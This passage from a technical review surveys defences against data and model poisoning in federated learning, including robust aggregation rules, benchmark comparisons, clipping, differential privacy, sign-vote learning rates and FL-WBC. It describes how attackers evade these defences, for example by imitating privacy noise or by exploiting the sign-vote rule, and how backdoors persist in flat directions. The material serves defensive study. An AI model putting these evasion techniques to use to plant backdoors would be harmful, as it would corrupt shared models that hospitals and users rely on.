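3. Keep the group that contains the known clients, or the group nearest to them, along with the isolated updates.
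4. Generate artificial points at the edge of the honest group and repeat the grouping, so that honest but unusual updates can join the group through these points.
5. Average the real updates in the final group.

The average is unweighted, so a malicious client gains nothing by overstating its sample count. The tests used 20 clients for images and 50 for news recommendation, with three model poisoning attacks and no data poisoning. Each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under the A Little Is Enough attack. Guessing would score 10%.

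| | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean collapsed at 60%, as expected, because all three assume an honest majority. The middle column is more worrying, because the median and the trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging even though only two of the 20 clients were malicious. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows how EnCAgg works, keeps its updates close to the honest ones in the two projected directions, and hides the damage in all the others. Against this attacker, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%.

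The method of Dou and colleagues, SafeFL, makes its own test data. The server stores the global models of the first 25 or 30 rounds, during which it averages only the largest cluster of client models. It then searches for 100 artificial samples (X, Y) that would reproduce this stretch of training. If w_a is the stored model of round a, and ŵ is the result of training w_a on the artificial samples for 15 steps, the search minimises

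‖ŵ − w_(a+15)‖²

In later rounds, the server measures the loss of each client's model on these samples. One version of SafeFL keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median. Another groups clients by loss and keeps the largest group.

The tests covered five image datasets and between 100 and 400 clients, of whom 30% were malicious and attacked in every round. The grouping version classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly under each of six attacks. FLDetector's accuracy varied much more. On CIFAR-10, it classified every client correctly when the attackers scaled up their updates, but only 69% when some of them instead used a backdoor split into several parts.

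Some of the detection figures are hard to accept. Dou and colleagues say that the median version rejects about half of the clients in every round. If no client is malicious, it should classify about 50% of them correctly, but they report 94% on CIFAR-10. This problem does not directly affect the grouping version, though it makes an independent test desirable.

GShield, EnCAgg and SafeFL all need some clients or some rounds to be clean, but an honest client may not have clean data. If one of EnCAgg's two known hospitals has unknowingly collected poisoned records, those records help define what the server treats as normal. The same happens in GShield if the clients' data is already poisoned when training starts.

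### How 17 defences compare

Each method does well in its own paper, so an independent comparison is more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They used two training procedures (one local pass per round or several) and two kinds of data distribution (the same for every client or heterogeneous), which gives 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round. Eight of the attacks were model poisoning. The benchmark counts the other seven as data poisoning, but five of them also manipulate the training or the update.

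The figures below are averages over the attacks, training procedures and data distributions.

| | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | The same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate under data poisoning, digits | The same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
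| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | did not run | 47.9% | did not run |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |

No defence was best in every column. FLTrust had the highest accuracy of all 17 under model poisoning, but the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case for FLTrust. Krum was designed for falsified updates, yet it was worse than plain averaging under model poisoning on the digits and among the best defences against data poisoning. Multi-Krum had the lowest attack success rate on CIFAR-10, and its model was still useful, with a clean accuracy of 68.0% under these attacks compared with 64.2% for plain averaging.

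Norm clipping scales down any update that exceeds a fixed length. It clearly helped against model poisoning, where many attacks depend on large updates, but it lowered the success rate of data poisoning attacks by only one to three percentage points. A client that trains honestly on poisoned samples may send an update of normal length.

BadNets, one of the simplest data poisoning attacks, was also the most successful. It plants a backdoor through the training images and does not tamper with the update directly. Its attack success rate, averaged over the defences, was 73% on the digits and 74% on CIFAR-10, the highest of the seven. An honest client with the same images would send the same update. But the benchmark poisoned only a minority of clients and altered 20 of every 64 of their images, so it does not show how well the rules work when every client has a few poisoned images.

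In a further test on the digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under model poisoning, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLTrust's by about 1%. Krum's guarantee requires twice the number of attackers plus 2 to be less than the number of clients. The test with 24 attackers just misses this condition, because 2 × 24 + 2 equals 50.

Heterogeneous data made nearly everything worse. When clients trained for one pass per round on the digits, the median's accuracy under model poisoning was 91.9% with identically distributed data and 52.3% with heterogeneous data. FLTrust fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Krum's clean accuracy under data poisoning on CIFAR-10 dropped from 72.6% to 44.6%. For data poisoning, the benchmark combines both aims of a defence in one score:

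accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success rate

A perfect defence would score 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 with identically distributed data and about 1.6 with heterogeneous data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available for heterogeneous data, which federations normally have.

The defences also differ in speed. Most Krum-type and median-type rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long. Averaging is so fast that a slowdown of 15 to 53 times hardly matters. Sameera and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for Krum and 0.02 seconds for the median on the clothing images.

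Results like these depend heavily on how well the experimenters tuned the attacks, so a defence that looks safe in a benchmark may have faced a weak version of the attack. In the benchmark, A Little Is Enough barely lowered the average accuracy across the defences on CIFAR-10, from 71.2% to 70.1%. In the EnCAgg tests, the same attack by two clients out of 20 cut the accuracy of plain averaging on the same dataset from 82% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula for the size of the attack gave values that were too small on CIFAR-10 and needed adjusting by hand.

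New attacks also keep getting past these rules. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report in *XFED* that malicious clients evaded eight established defences in tests on six datasets, without communicating with one another or knowing the server's defence. They found that a trusted dataset on the server can help, but object that holding one violates a basic principle of federated learning.

### When every client holds some poison

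So far, the poison has been in some clients and not in others. If it is interspersed evenly, comparing clients with one another fails for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that every client takes one gradient step on all its data and that a share p of its samples is poisoned. The gradient is an average over the samples, so client k's update is

gₖ = (1 − p) cₖ + p qₖ

where cₖ is the update its clean samples alone would give and qₖ is the one its poisoned samples alone would give. The difference between two clients j and k is

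gⱼ − gₖ = (1 − p)(cⱼ − cₖ) + p(qⱼ − qₖ)

If the poisoned samples teach the same backdoor everywhere, qⱼ and qₖ are nearly equal to a common q, and the last term disappears. The clients then differ by 1 − p times as much as they would without any poison, so they look slightly more alike than clean clients do. If their clean updates also equal a common c, every client sends exactly the same thing:

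g = c + p(q − c)

The shift p(q − c) is in every update, and no distance between the updates reveals it.

The aggregation rules pass this shift on. If A stands for the mean, the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, multiplying all its inputs by 1 − p and adding pq to them does the same to its output:

A(g₁, …, gₙ) = (1 − p) A(c₁, …, cₙ) + p q

This holds for Krum because all the squared distances shrink by the same factor, (1 − p)², so the same client still has the lowest score.

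Suppose five clients would send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 if all their data were clean. Now suppose a tenth of each client's samples are poisoned, and these samples alone would give an update of 6. The clients then send 1.23, 1.41, 1.50, 1.59 and 1.77. The mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum all shift from 1.00 to 1.50, while the gap between the highest and lowest updates narrows from 0.60 to 0.54.

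A clean dataset on the server doesn't solve the problem if the server uses it only to rank clients. Suppose the model has two parameters, the clean update is (1, 0) and the poisoned samples alone would give (0, 6). With p = 0.1, every client sends (0.9, 0.6) and gets an FLTrust score of 0.83. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so equal scores cancel out. It returns the clients' common update rescaled to the length of the server's update, which is (0.83, 0.55) and still pushes the model towards the backdoor. The references in GShield, EnCAgg and SafeFL are weaker still in this case, because they come from clients or past global models that already contain the poison.

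The result depends on an even spread. If the clean and poisoned updates are alike across clients but the poisoned shares pⱼ and pₖ differ, then

gⱼ − gₖ = (pⱼ − pₖ)(q − c)

A hospital with 20% poisoned records therefore stands out among hospitals with 1%, unless the natural differences between hospitals are larger than the effect of the poison. If fewer than half of the clients hold any poison, the median can stay close to the clean value. Filtering can help even when the clients are honest, as long as the poison is concentrated in a few of them. With several local steps, the formula is approximate because the gradients change along the way, but there is no obvious reason this would help the server. Experiments with interspersed poison are covered later, with the methods that clients run themselves.

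### What honest clients lose

Filtering makes the model worse even when nobody attacks. Krum keeps a single update, so with 20 equal clients it discards 95% of each round's work. In the EnCAgg tests without an attack, Krum lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.5 percentage points, and the median lowered it by almost 20. On news recommendation, plain averaging scored 65.2 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50, and Krum scored only 52.9.

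Detectors also exclude honest clients. Dou and colleagues ran several detectors on CIFAR-10 without any malicious clients. FLTrust kept 82% of the clients, and its final model was 81% accurate. FLDetector kept 65% and reached 77% accuracy, while FLAME, which combines filtering with clipping and noise, kept 57% and reached 72%. The grouping version of SafeFL kept every client and reached 84%.

The excluded clients are probably often those with unusual data, such as the only clinic that treats a rare disease. Average accuracy may barely fall even if the model does worse on that disease, because patients who have it are rare in the test data too.

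A milder response limits the damage from false alarms. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client only for the current round, partly because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. In a federation of institutions, the operator could also ask a flagged client to check its records. A false alarm would then take up some staff time at a hospital without removing it from the federation.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

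All of these methods require the server to see each client's update, or at least something computed from it. Krum needs the distance between every pair, the median needs all the values of each parameter, and FLTrust needs the angle of every update. But secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. If three clients send 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 and the median is 1. If they send 0, 0 and 3, the sum is still 3 but the median is 0, so the server cannot compute the median from the sum.

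Applying secure aggregation within small groups and then taking the median of the group averages hides individual updates but weakens the defense against attackers. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, the server sees only ten averages. A single attacker can corrupt a group's average, so five attackers in different groups can corrupt half the averages, which is more than the median can tolerate. The median of the 100 separate updates can tolerate up to 49 attackers. Rejecting a group that contains one attacker also discards the work of nine honest clients. Larger groups hide each client better but make both problems worse.

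Cryptographic protocols can apply some of these filters to updates that the server cannot read, but they require more computation and communication. Without these protocols, the operator has to choose between hiding the clients' updates from the server and letting the server look for bad ones.

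## Clipping updates and adding noise

In clipping, the server limits the length of every update so that no client can move the model far in a single round. It can then add random noise to reduce the effect of any poisoning that remains. Unlike filtering, this doesn't require the server to decide which clients to distrust, so every client stays in the federation. However, neither step identifies poisoned samples or clients.

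### What clipping guarantees in one round

The length of an update g, written ‖g‖ and also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server chooses a limit M and replaces each update with

clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / M)

The server leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most M, and scales a longer one down to length M without changing its direction. The server could reject long updates instead, but Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that an attacker who knows M can always stay within it. Rejecting and scaling down therefore have the same effect against such an attacker.

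Suppose n clients take part, f of them malicious, and the server averages the clipped updates with equal weights. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the malicious clients' part of the average obeys

‖(1/n) Σ clip(gᵢ)‖ ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖clip(gᵢ)‖ ≤ fM / n

where both sums run over the f malicious clients. With n = 100, f = 1 and M = 1, an attacker who sends an update of length 50 contributes 50 / 100 = 0.5 to the average if the server doesn't clip, and 0.01 if it does.

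This bound covers a single round. An attacker who takes part in 500 rounds and sends an update in the same direction each time can contribute up to 5 in total, ten times the effect of the one unclipped update. The actual effect may be smaller, because honest clients' updates may counteract the attacker's in the meantime. A phone that trains only once can contribute at most 0.01. Clipping protects small federations much less, because a malicious hospital in a federation of five can contribute 0.2 in every round.

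The equal weights are essential. If the server weighted clients by the sample counts they report, a malicious client could claim a million samples and get most of the weight, even with a short update. The server has to ignore the counts or cap them. It also has to see each update to clip it, so under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, the clients must clip their own updates and prove cryptographically that they did.

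### Clipping limits size but not direction

Norm clipping did little against data poisoning in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and the earlier two-parameter example helps explain why. The client with a tenth of its samples poisoned sent the update (0.9, 0.6), whose length of 1.08 is barely more than the clean update's 1. A clipping limit of 1.5 would leave this update unchanged, and a limit of 1 would shrink it to (0.83, 0.55), which still pushes the second parameter towards the backdoor.

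A much lower limit would reduce the push towards the backdoor, but it would shrink the useful part of the update by the same factor. Clipping only changes how much each client counts relative to the others, so the ratio of poisoned to honest signal within one client's update stays the same.

Plain clipping measures length from zero, so the limit must leave room for whatever the honest updates have in common. Centred clipping measures the distance from a reference point v instead, for example the result of the previous round:

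new result = v + (1/n) Σ clip(gᵢ − v)

Suppose four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and an attacker sends −10. Plain clipping needs a limit of 1.3 to leave the honest updates intact. The attacker's update then counts as −1.3, and the average is 0.56, well below the honest clients' average of 1.03. With v = 1.0, centred clipping needs a limit of only 0.3. The attacker's update then counts as 0.7, and the average is 0.96.

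*DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks by a single client, tests its attack against MANC, a defence that uses the coordinate-wise median as its reference point and suppresses updates that deviate too far from it.

Centred clipping does not help when every client holds some poison, because the centre moves towards the clients' poisoned updates. In the earlier example of interspersed poison, the clients' updates shifted from around 1.00 to 1.23, 1.41, 1.50, 1.59 and 1.77. If they send these same values in every round, and the server starts at v = 1.0 with a limit of 0.3, its results over three rounds are 1.29, 1.46 and 1.50, so the poison reaches its full effect two rounds later than it would without the limit.

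### FLAME and CRFL

FLAME combines filtering with both methods of this section. The server first clusters the updates by cosine similarity to remove those that point in an unusual direction. It then clips the remaining updates to a limit that adapts to the current round, to shorten any malicious ones that got through, and adds noise to weaken any backdoor that is left. The operator has to guess how many attackers there are. In *DOPA*'s tests, the server assumed at most two, so the clustering step looked for a group of n − 2 clients. Guessing too high or too low makes FLAME work less well, and it can exclude many honest clients even when nobody attacks.

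Unlike FLAME, which offers no guarantee, CRFL offers a certificate. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes CRFL as clipping the aggregated model's parameters, rather than the clients' updates, and adding noise to them. The server therefore doesn't need to see individual updates for this step, so it could presumably run CRFL with secure aggregation.

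The certificate guarantees that the model's answer to a given test input will not change as long as the attack stays below a certain strength. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes this threshold in certified defences as a number of compromised clients or a size of change to the test input. A certified answer may still be wrong, so researchers usually count the test inputs on which the model is both stable and correct.

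The guarantee reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, heterogeneous data and no attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.1% for CRFL and 86.6% for plain averaging. Another certified method trains many global models, for example 500, on different subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote, so one malicious client can corrupt only the models whose subsets include it. Its accuracy was 74.2%, and clients need enough memory for all the models. Operators would lose 12 to 22 percentage points whether or not anyone attacks, which is acceptable only if they are very worried about backdoors.

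### Two levels of differential privacy

Clipping followed by noise is also the standard recipe for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one participant or record. According to Xie and colleagues, Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri already use it in federated learning. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data, and let E be any set of possible results of training. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

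P(E given D) ≤ e^ε · P(E given D′) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5.

This also limits poisoning, since a model that barely depends on any one record cannot be changed much by altering that record. But the protection depends on what counts as one unit of data.

With client-level privacy, the unit is everything that one client holds. The server clips each update to a length S, adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of participants m:

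w_new = w + (1/m) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

The standard deviation of the noise is a multiple of S. This level suits phones, where each client is one person.

With sample-level privacy, the unit is a single training example. The client does the work, because only the client can compute per-sample gradients. For each example x in a batch of b, it clips the gradient g(x) to a length C, adds up the results, adds noise and divides by b:

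ĝ = (1/b) · (Σ g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖ / C) + noise)

This level suits hospitals and banks, which hold records on many people.

Sample-level clipping limits the influence of each sample on the client's update, which server-side clipping cannot do. If k samples in a batch of b are poisoned, clipping each sample's gradient to length C means they contribute at most kC/b to the batch gradient. Suppose clinic B trains on all 300 of its records at once, 6 of them are poisoned, and each of the 6 would produce a gradient of length 40, all in the same direction. Without clipping, they add 6 × 40 / 300 = 0.8 to the clinic's gradient. With C = 1, they add at most 0.02, and the clinic does not need to know which records are poisoned. Clipping probably also weakens the influence of unusual but genuine records, such as those of patients with a rare disease, because the model fits them poorly and their gradients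 tend to be long too.

Clipping does little about poisoned samples whose gradients are no larger than those of other samples. It also reduces accuracy if the limit is too tight. In an experiment with handwritten digits in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) lowered the clipping limit C from 10 to 1. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 72%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 89% to 62%.

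### How many poisoned samples the guarantee covers

The definition above compares datasets that differ in one unit. If they differ in k units, the factor becomes e^(kε) and δ grows as well, so the guarantee weakens quickly as k increases.

Suppose that training without any poison would produce a model with a certain dangerous flaw in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, one poisoned sample can raise this to at most 2.7%, if δ is small enough to ignore. For six poisoned samples, the bound is 403 times the original 1%, which exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. At ε = 0.1, six samples can raise the risk to at most 1.8%, but reaching that ε takes much more noise.

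Xie and colleagues derive two certificates from this kind of bound. Both hold for every method of poisoning, provided that at most k clients or k samples are poisoned. A certified prediction guarantees that the poisoning does not change the model's answer to a test input. Certified attack inefficacy limits how far the attackers can get towards their goal.

A short calculation shows how a certified prediction works. Over repeated training runs, let the model give answer A to some input in a share p_A of the runs, and its next most common answer in a share p_B. Ignoring δ, an attacker with k units can lower p_A to e^(−kε) p_A at worst and raise p_B to e^(kε) p_B. Answer A stays ahead if

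k < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε)

With some invented values:

| ε | p_A | p_B | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the middle row, we assume the extra noise does no harm. In the last row, the noise has made the model's answers almost random, so there is no clear answer left to protect. In practice, an operator would also have to train the model many times to estimate the two shares.

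Xie and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on images and tweets with five types of poisoning attack. Moderately strong privacy improved certified predictions, but very strong privacy made them worse, probably because the models had become too inaccurate. Certified attack inefficacy always improved with more privacy, because a model that learns little from its training data also learns little of the backdoor. More heterogeneous data reduced the number of attackers that a certified prediction could tolerate. Two training algorithms with the same privacy guarantee could also give different certificates, so an operator cannot judge a model's robustness from ε alone.

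For interspersed poison, k is the total number of poisoned samples or clients across the federation. If each of 1,000 clients has two poisoned samples, then k is 2,000 at the sample level and 1,000 at the client level. No practical ε gives a useful guarantee when k is this large, so the certificates are useful only against an attacker who has reached a few samples or a few clients.

### When a client does not comply

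With client-level privacy, the server clips the updates and adds the noise, so the bound holds whatever a malicious client sends. For sample-level privacy, the server has to trust every client to clip its own gradients. Clinic A, which sent 21.00 without using any data, would skip that step. The bound kC/b would then not apply, because the clinic's update need not be an average of clipped gradients.

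Li and colleagues measured the difference by training a model to read handwritten digits across 120 clients, with 30 taking part in each round. Six of the 30 were malicious, and half of their images carried a white square as the trigger. At ε = 1, with no other defence, the attack success rate was 77% when the malicious clients followed the privacy rules and 99.7% when they ignored them. At ε = 5, the rates were 97% and almost 100%, so the noise offered hardly any protection even when every client complied.

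In these tests, the compliant attackers most resemble honest clients with poisoned data, since both follow the same privacy rules. Normally, far fewer than half of an honest client's images will be poisoned, so sample-level privacy should protect better against a few stray poisoned records than these figures suggest, but the tests did not cover that case.

### How noise hides poisoned updates

Privacy noise can also defeat the filters from the previous section. Suppose two honest updates lie 0.5 apart, and a malicious update lies 2 away from both. The squared distances are 0.25 and 4, which a method like Krum can easily tell apart. If every client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a million parameters, every squared distance grows by about 2 × 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 20,000. This increase varies randomly by about 28, which is enough to hide the original gap of 3.75.

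Averaging reduces independent noise but preserves a push that several clients share, so the backdoor does not average out as the noise does. If 6 of 30 clients each push the model by 2 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.4. Noise of 0.1 per client along that direction averages out to about 0.1 / √30 = 0.018.

Li and colleagues tested six defences under these conditions. The table gives the attack success rates on handwritten digits with heterogeneous data and ε = 5. In the last column, the malicious clients coordinate to imitate the privacy noise.

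| Defence | What it examines | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip it | Attackers imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | the models' behaviour on extra data | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | distances between updates | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | angles between updates | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | six statistics, including distances and angles | 80% | 100% | 98% |
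| FreqFed | frequency patterns in the updates | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | other clients' votes | 82% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSight shows the effect most clearly. It kept 4% of the malicious updates and all of the honest ones when the attackers didn't add the noise, but kept every update when they did. FLAME kept 2% of the malicious updates and 70% of the honest ones without the noise, and 37% of the malicious updates and 59% of the honest ones with it.

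FreqFed is an exception, because it caught most of the attackers who added noise. With more noise, at ε = 1, the attack success rate under FreqFed rose from 12% to 61%. With less noise, at ε = 10, these attackers were easier to detect, and their success rate fell to between 11% and 14% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed. An operator who wants both privacy and filtering therefore faces a tradeoff, since more noise protects patients better but also makes attackers harder to filter out.

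Adding more noise on the server does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues had the server add its own noise after averaging, at a strength meant to give real privacy, the imitators' success rate fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the accuracy of guessing among ten digits.

### How many attackers to expect

Whether clipping is enough depends largely on the share of malicious clients, and researchers have long disagreed about what share is realistic. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor remained effective under clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants (50 out of 1,000). Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

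A year later, Sun and colleagues reported more encouraging results with fewer attackers. They used digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. One attacker took part either in every round (3.3% malicious clients) or in every tenth round (0.33%). The attack became much less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

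In most rounds of these tests, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates at 3 largely stopped the more frequent attack, with almost no effect on the main task. Clipping at 5 was not enough on its own, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues had no general method for choosing the clipping limit or the amount of noise. A real operator cannot tune them by measuring how well the backdoor works, because its trigger is unknown.

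Results were less consistent on other data. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without reducing accuracy, and clipping to a tighter limit and adding weak noise cut it to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. The weak noise also did not give participants reasonable privacy.

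Shejwalkar and colleagues then argued that most research assumed far too many attackers. An app like Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They considered it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or to take over the software of up to 0.01%. At their estimate of about $25 a phone, buying even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too, in which case no defence on the server would help.

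These shares come from expert surveys and discussions, not from counts of real attacks. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such systems and knows their security well but also has an interest in their reputation.

At the shares they considered realistic, even plain averaging mostly kept its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. Model poisoning did more damage on a dataset of shopping records, lowering accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm clipping, the losses were at most about one percentage point. Limiting how much data each client could contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

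Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the slow attack that the bound fM/n allows. They ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, ten times the share they consider realistic for model poisoning. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Attackers were so few that many rounds included none, so honest clients could repair the damage.

For federations of institutions, they found that data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging, whether the compromised users were concentrated in a few institutions or spread evenly over all of them. The even spread is close to interspersed poison. They dismissed model poisoning in this setting because banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

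All of these experiments used untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model worse at everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences but barely affects overall accuracy. Their results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors designed to preserve overall accuracy.

The newer experiments also show that the number of attackers matters greatly. When clients took part at random, the coordinated attack of Li and colleagues succeeded more than 97% of the time with 20% malicious clients, and between 81% and 98% of the time with 10%. At 5% it was weaker and depended more on the defence. These results do not contradict the 2021 findings for phones, because the experiments did not test shares as low as 0.1%. They are more relevant to small federations of institutions, where a single dishonest member can make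 up a share as large as those tested.

The realistic shares from 2021 also assume that an attacker must bear the cost of compromising devices or their data one by one. An attacker who plants poisoned examples in a public collection, as Zhao and colleagues describe, avoids that cost and may reach most clients at once.

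## Changing the training procedure instead of the data

Clipping shortens a client's whole update. A defence can also act on individual parameters or change how clients and the server train, without changing the samples. Raj and colleagues define robustness in federated learning as either staying unaffected by an attack or recovering from it automatically. Most of the methods in this section are designed for recovery, on the assumption that some poison will get into the model.

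### Reversing steps on which clients disagree

The robust learning rate, proposed in *Defending Against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020), is a rule for the server. For each parameter j, the server counts how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it, and takes the difference:

v[j] = |Σₖ sign(gₖ[j])|

The server applies the average update to parameter j as usual if v[j] is at least a threshold θ, and otherwise reverses the update's sign before applying it.

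With ten clients and a threshold of 6, the server keeps a step if the vote is at least 8 to 2, a margin of 6. If the vote is closer, such as 6 to 4, the server reverses the step.

Reversing a step does more against a backdoor than skipping it. Suppose a parameter matters only to the backdoor. Five honest clients happen to send +0.01, four send −0.01, and the attacker sends +1. The average is +0.101 and the vote is 6 to 4, so the server reverses the step and moves the parameter by −0.101. A larger update from the attacker would move the model further away from the backdoor.

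However, an attacker who knows the rule can exploit it by sending −1. The vote is then 5 to 5 and the average is −0.099, so the server moves the parameter by +0.099, as the attacker wanted. Clipping would slow this attack but not prevent it. The rule therefore seems safer against clients that train normally on poisoned data than against an attacker who can choose any update.

The threshold also has to suit the number of attackers f among the n clients. If all the attackers oppose a step that every honest client supports, the vote is n − 2f, so a higher threshold would let them reverse any step. If honest clients leave a parameter alone, the attackers can produce a vote of f by themselves, so the threshold must be higher than that:

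f < θ ≤ n − 2f

For ten clients, this allows thresholds from 3 to 6 with two attackers, but only a threshold of 4 with three attackers. With four attackers, no threshold works in the worst case.

Honest clients with heterogeneous data often disagree too. If only one of ten clinics treats a certain disease, the other nine may be split on the parameters needed to recognise it. With the median, that clinic would have little influence on these parameters, but the robust learning rate can move them in the opposite direction to the clinic's update, so the model may get worse at recognising the disease.

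When most clients carry the same poison, voting does not remove it. In the earlier two-parameter example, a tenth of every client's samples were poisoned and every client sent (0.9, 0.6). The vote is 10 to 0 on both parameters, so the server applies the push towards the backdoor in full. Suppose instead that the clean samples of five clients would push the second parameter by +0.5 and those of the other five by −0.5. Without poison, the vote would be 5 to 5. With it, five clients send 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.05 and the other five send 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.6 = 0.15, so the vote becomes 10 to 0 in favour of a positive change.

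The rule still works when fewer clients are affected. If three of the ten push towards the backdoor and the other seven split 4 to 3, the vote is at most 7 to 3 and the server reverses the step. If six push towards it and the other four split evenly, the vote is 8 to 2 and the server keeps the step.

The server needs only two sums for each parameter, the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. This is an advantage over Krum and the median because secure aggregation could supply both sums without revealing any client's update. A malicious client could then submit a "sign" of 1,000 undetected, so clients would also have to prove that every sign is +1, 0 or −1.

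### Why an attack outlasts the attacker

Robust aggregation, clipping and the sign vote all act when the server combines the updates. An attack that gets past them can remain in the model long after the attacker has left. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021), named after white blood cells, explains why and proposes a change to honest clients' training that makes the attack fade.

Let δ be the difference between the attacked model and the model that would have resulted without the attack. When an honest client takes a training step from the attacked model, its gradient differs from the one it would have computed at the clean model by about Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step of size η, the remaining difference is

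δ_new = δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

If Hδ is zero, the client's loss is flat in the direction of δ, so training on the client's data doesn't shrink the difference.

For example, suppose an honest client's loss is (w₁ − 1)² and doesn't depend on w₂, and an attacker has shifted both parameters by 0.5. With η = 0.1, each honest step multiplies the shift in w₁ by 0.8, so it falls to about 0.05 after ten steps. The shift in w₂ stays at 0.5 no matter how many honest steps follow.

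Sun, Li and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, by measuring Hδ after each of ten attacks during training. It was 3.56 after the first attack, which faded quickly, and between 0.00 and 0.07 after the other nine. They could also strengthen the attack by steering δ into flat directions.

The server can't find these directions itself because H depends on the clients' data. The clients can't compute all of H either, because for a million parameters it has a trillion entries. FL-WBC uses a cheap approximation, in which an honest client does the following for each batch after the first:

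1. It takes an ordinary training step.
2. For each parameter, it subtracts the previous step from this one and divides the difference by η. A small result suggests that the loss is nearly flat in that parameter.
3. It draws a random number for each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation s.
4. Where the result from step 2 is no larger in size than the random number, it adds η times the random number to the parameter. It leaves the other parameters alone.

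If η = 0.1 and a parameter moved by 0.050 in the previous step and by 0.020 in this one, the difference divided by η is 0.3 in size. If the random number is 0.2, which is smaller, the client leaves the parameter alone. For another parameter that moved by 0.001 and then by 0.002, the same calculation gives 0.01. If its random number is 0.3, which is larger, the client adds η × 0.3 = 0.03 to the parameter. The client must store two earlier versions of the model, but it needs no extra gradient computations.

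The noise changes parameters at random rather than moving them back towards the clean model. It presumably works because the attack depends on precise values of parameters that honest training leaves untouched, so changing them disrupts the attack and does little harm to the client's own task.

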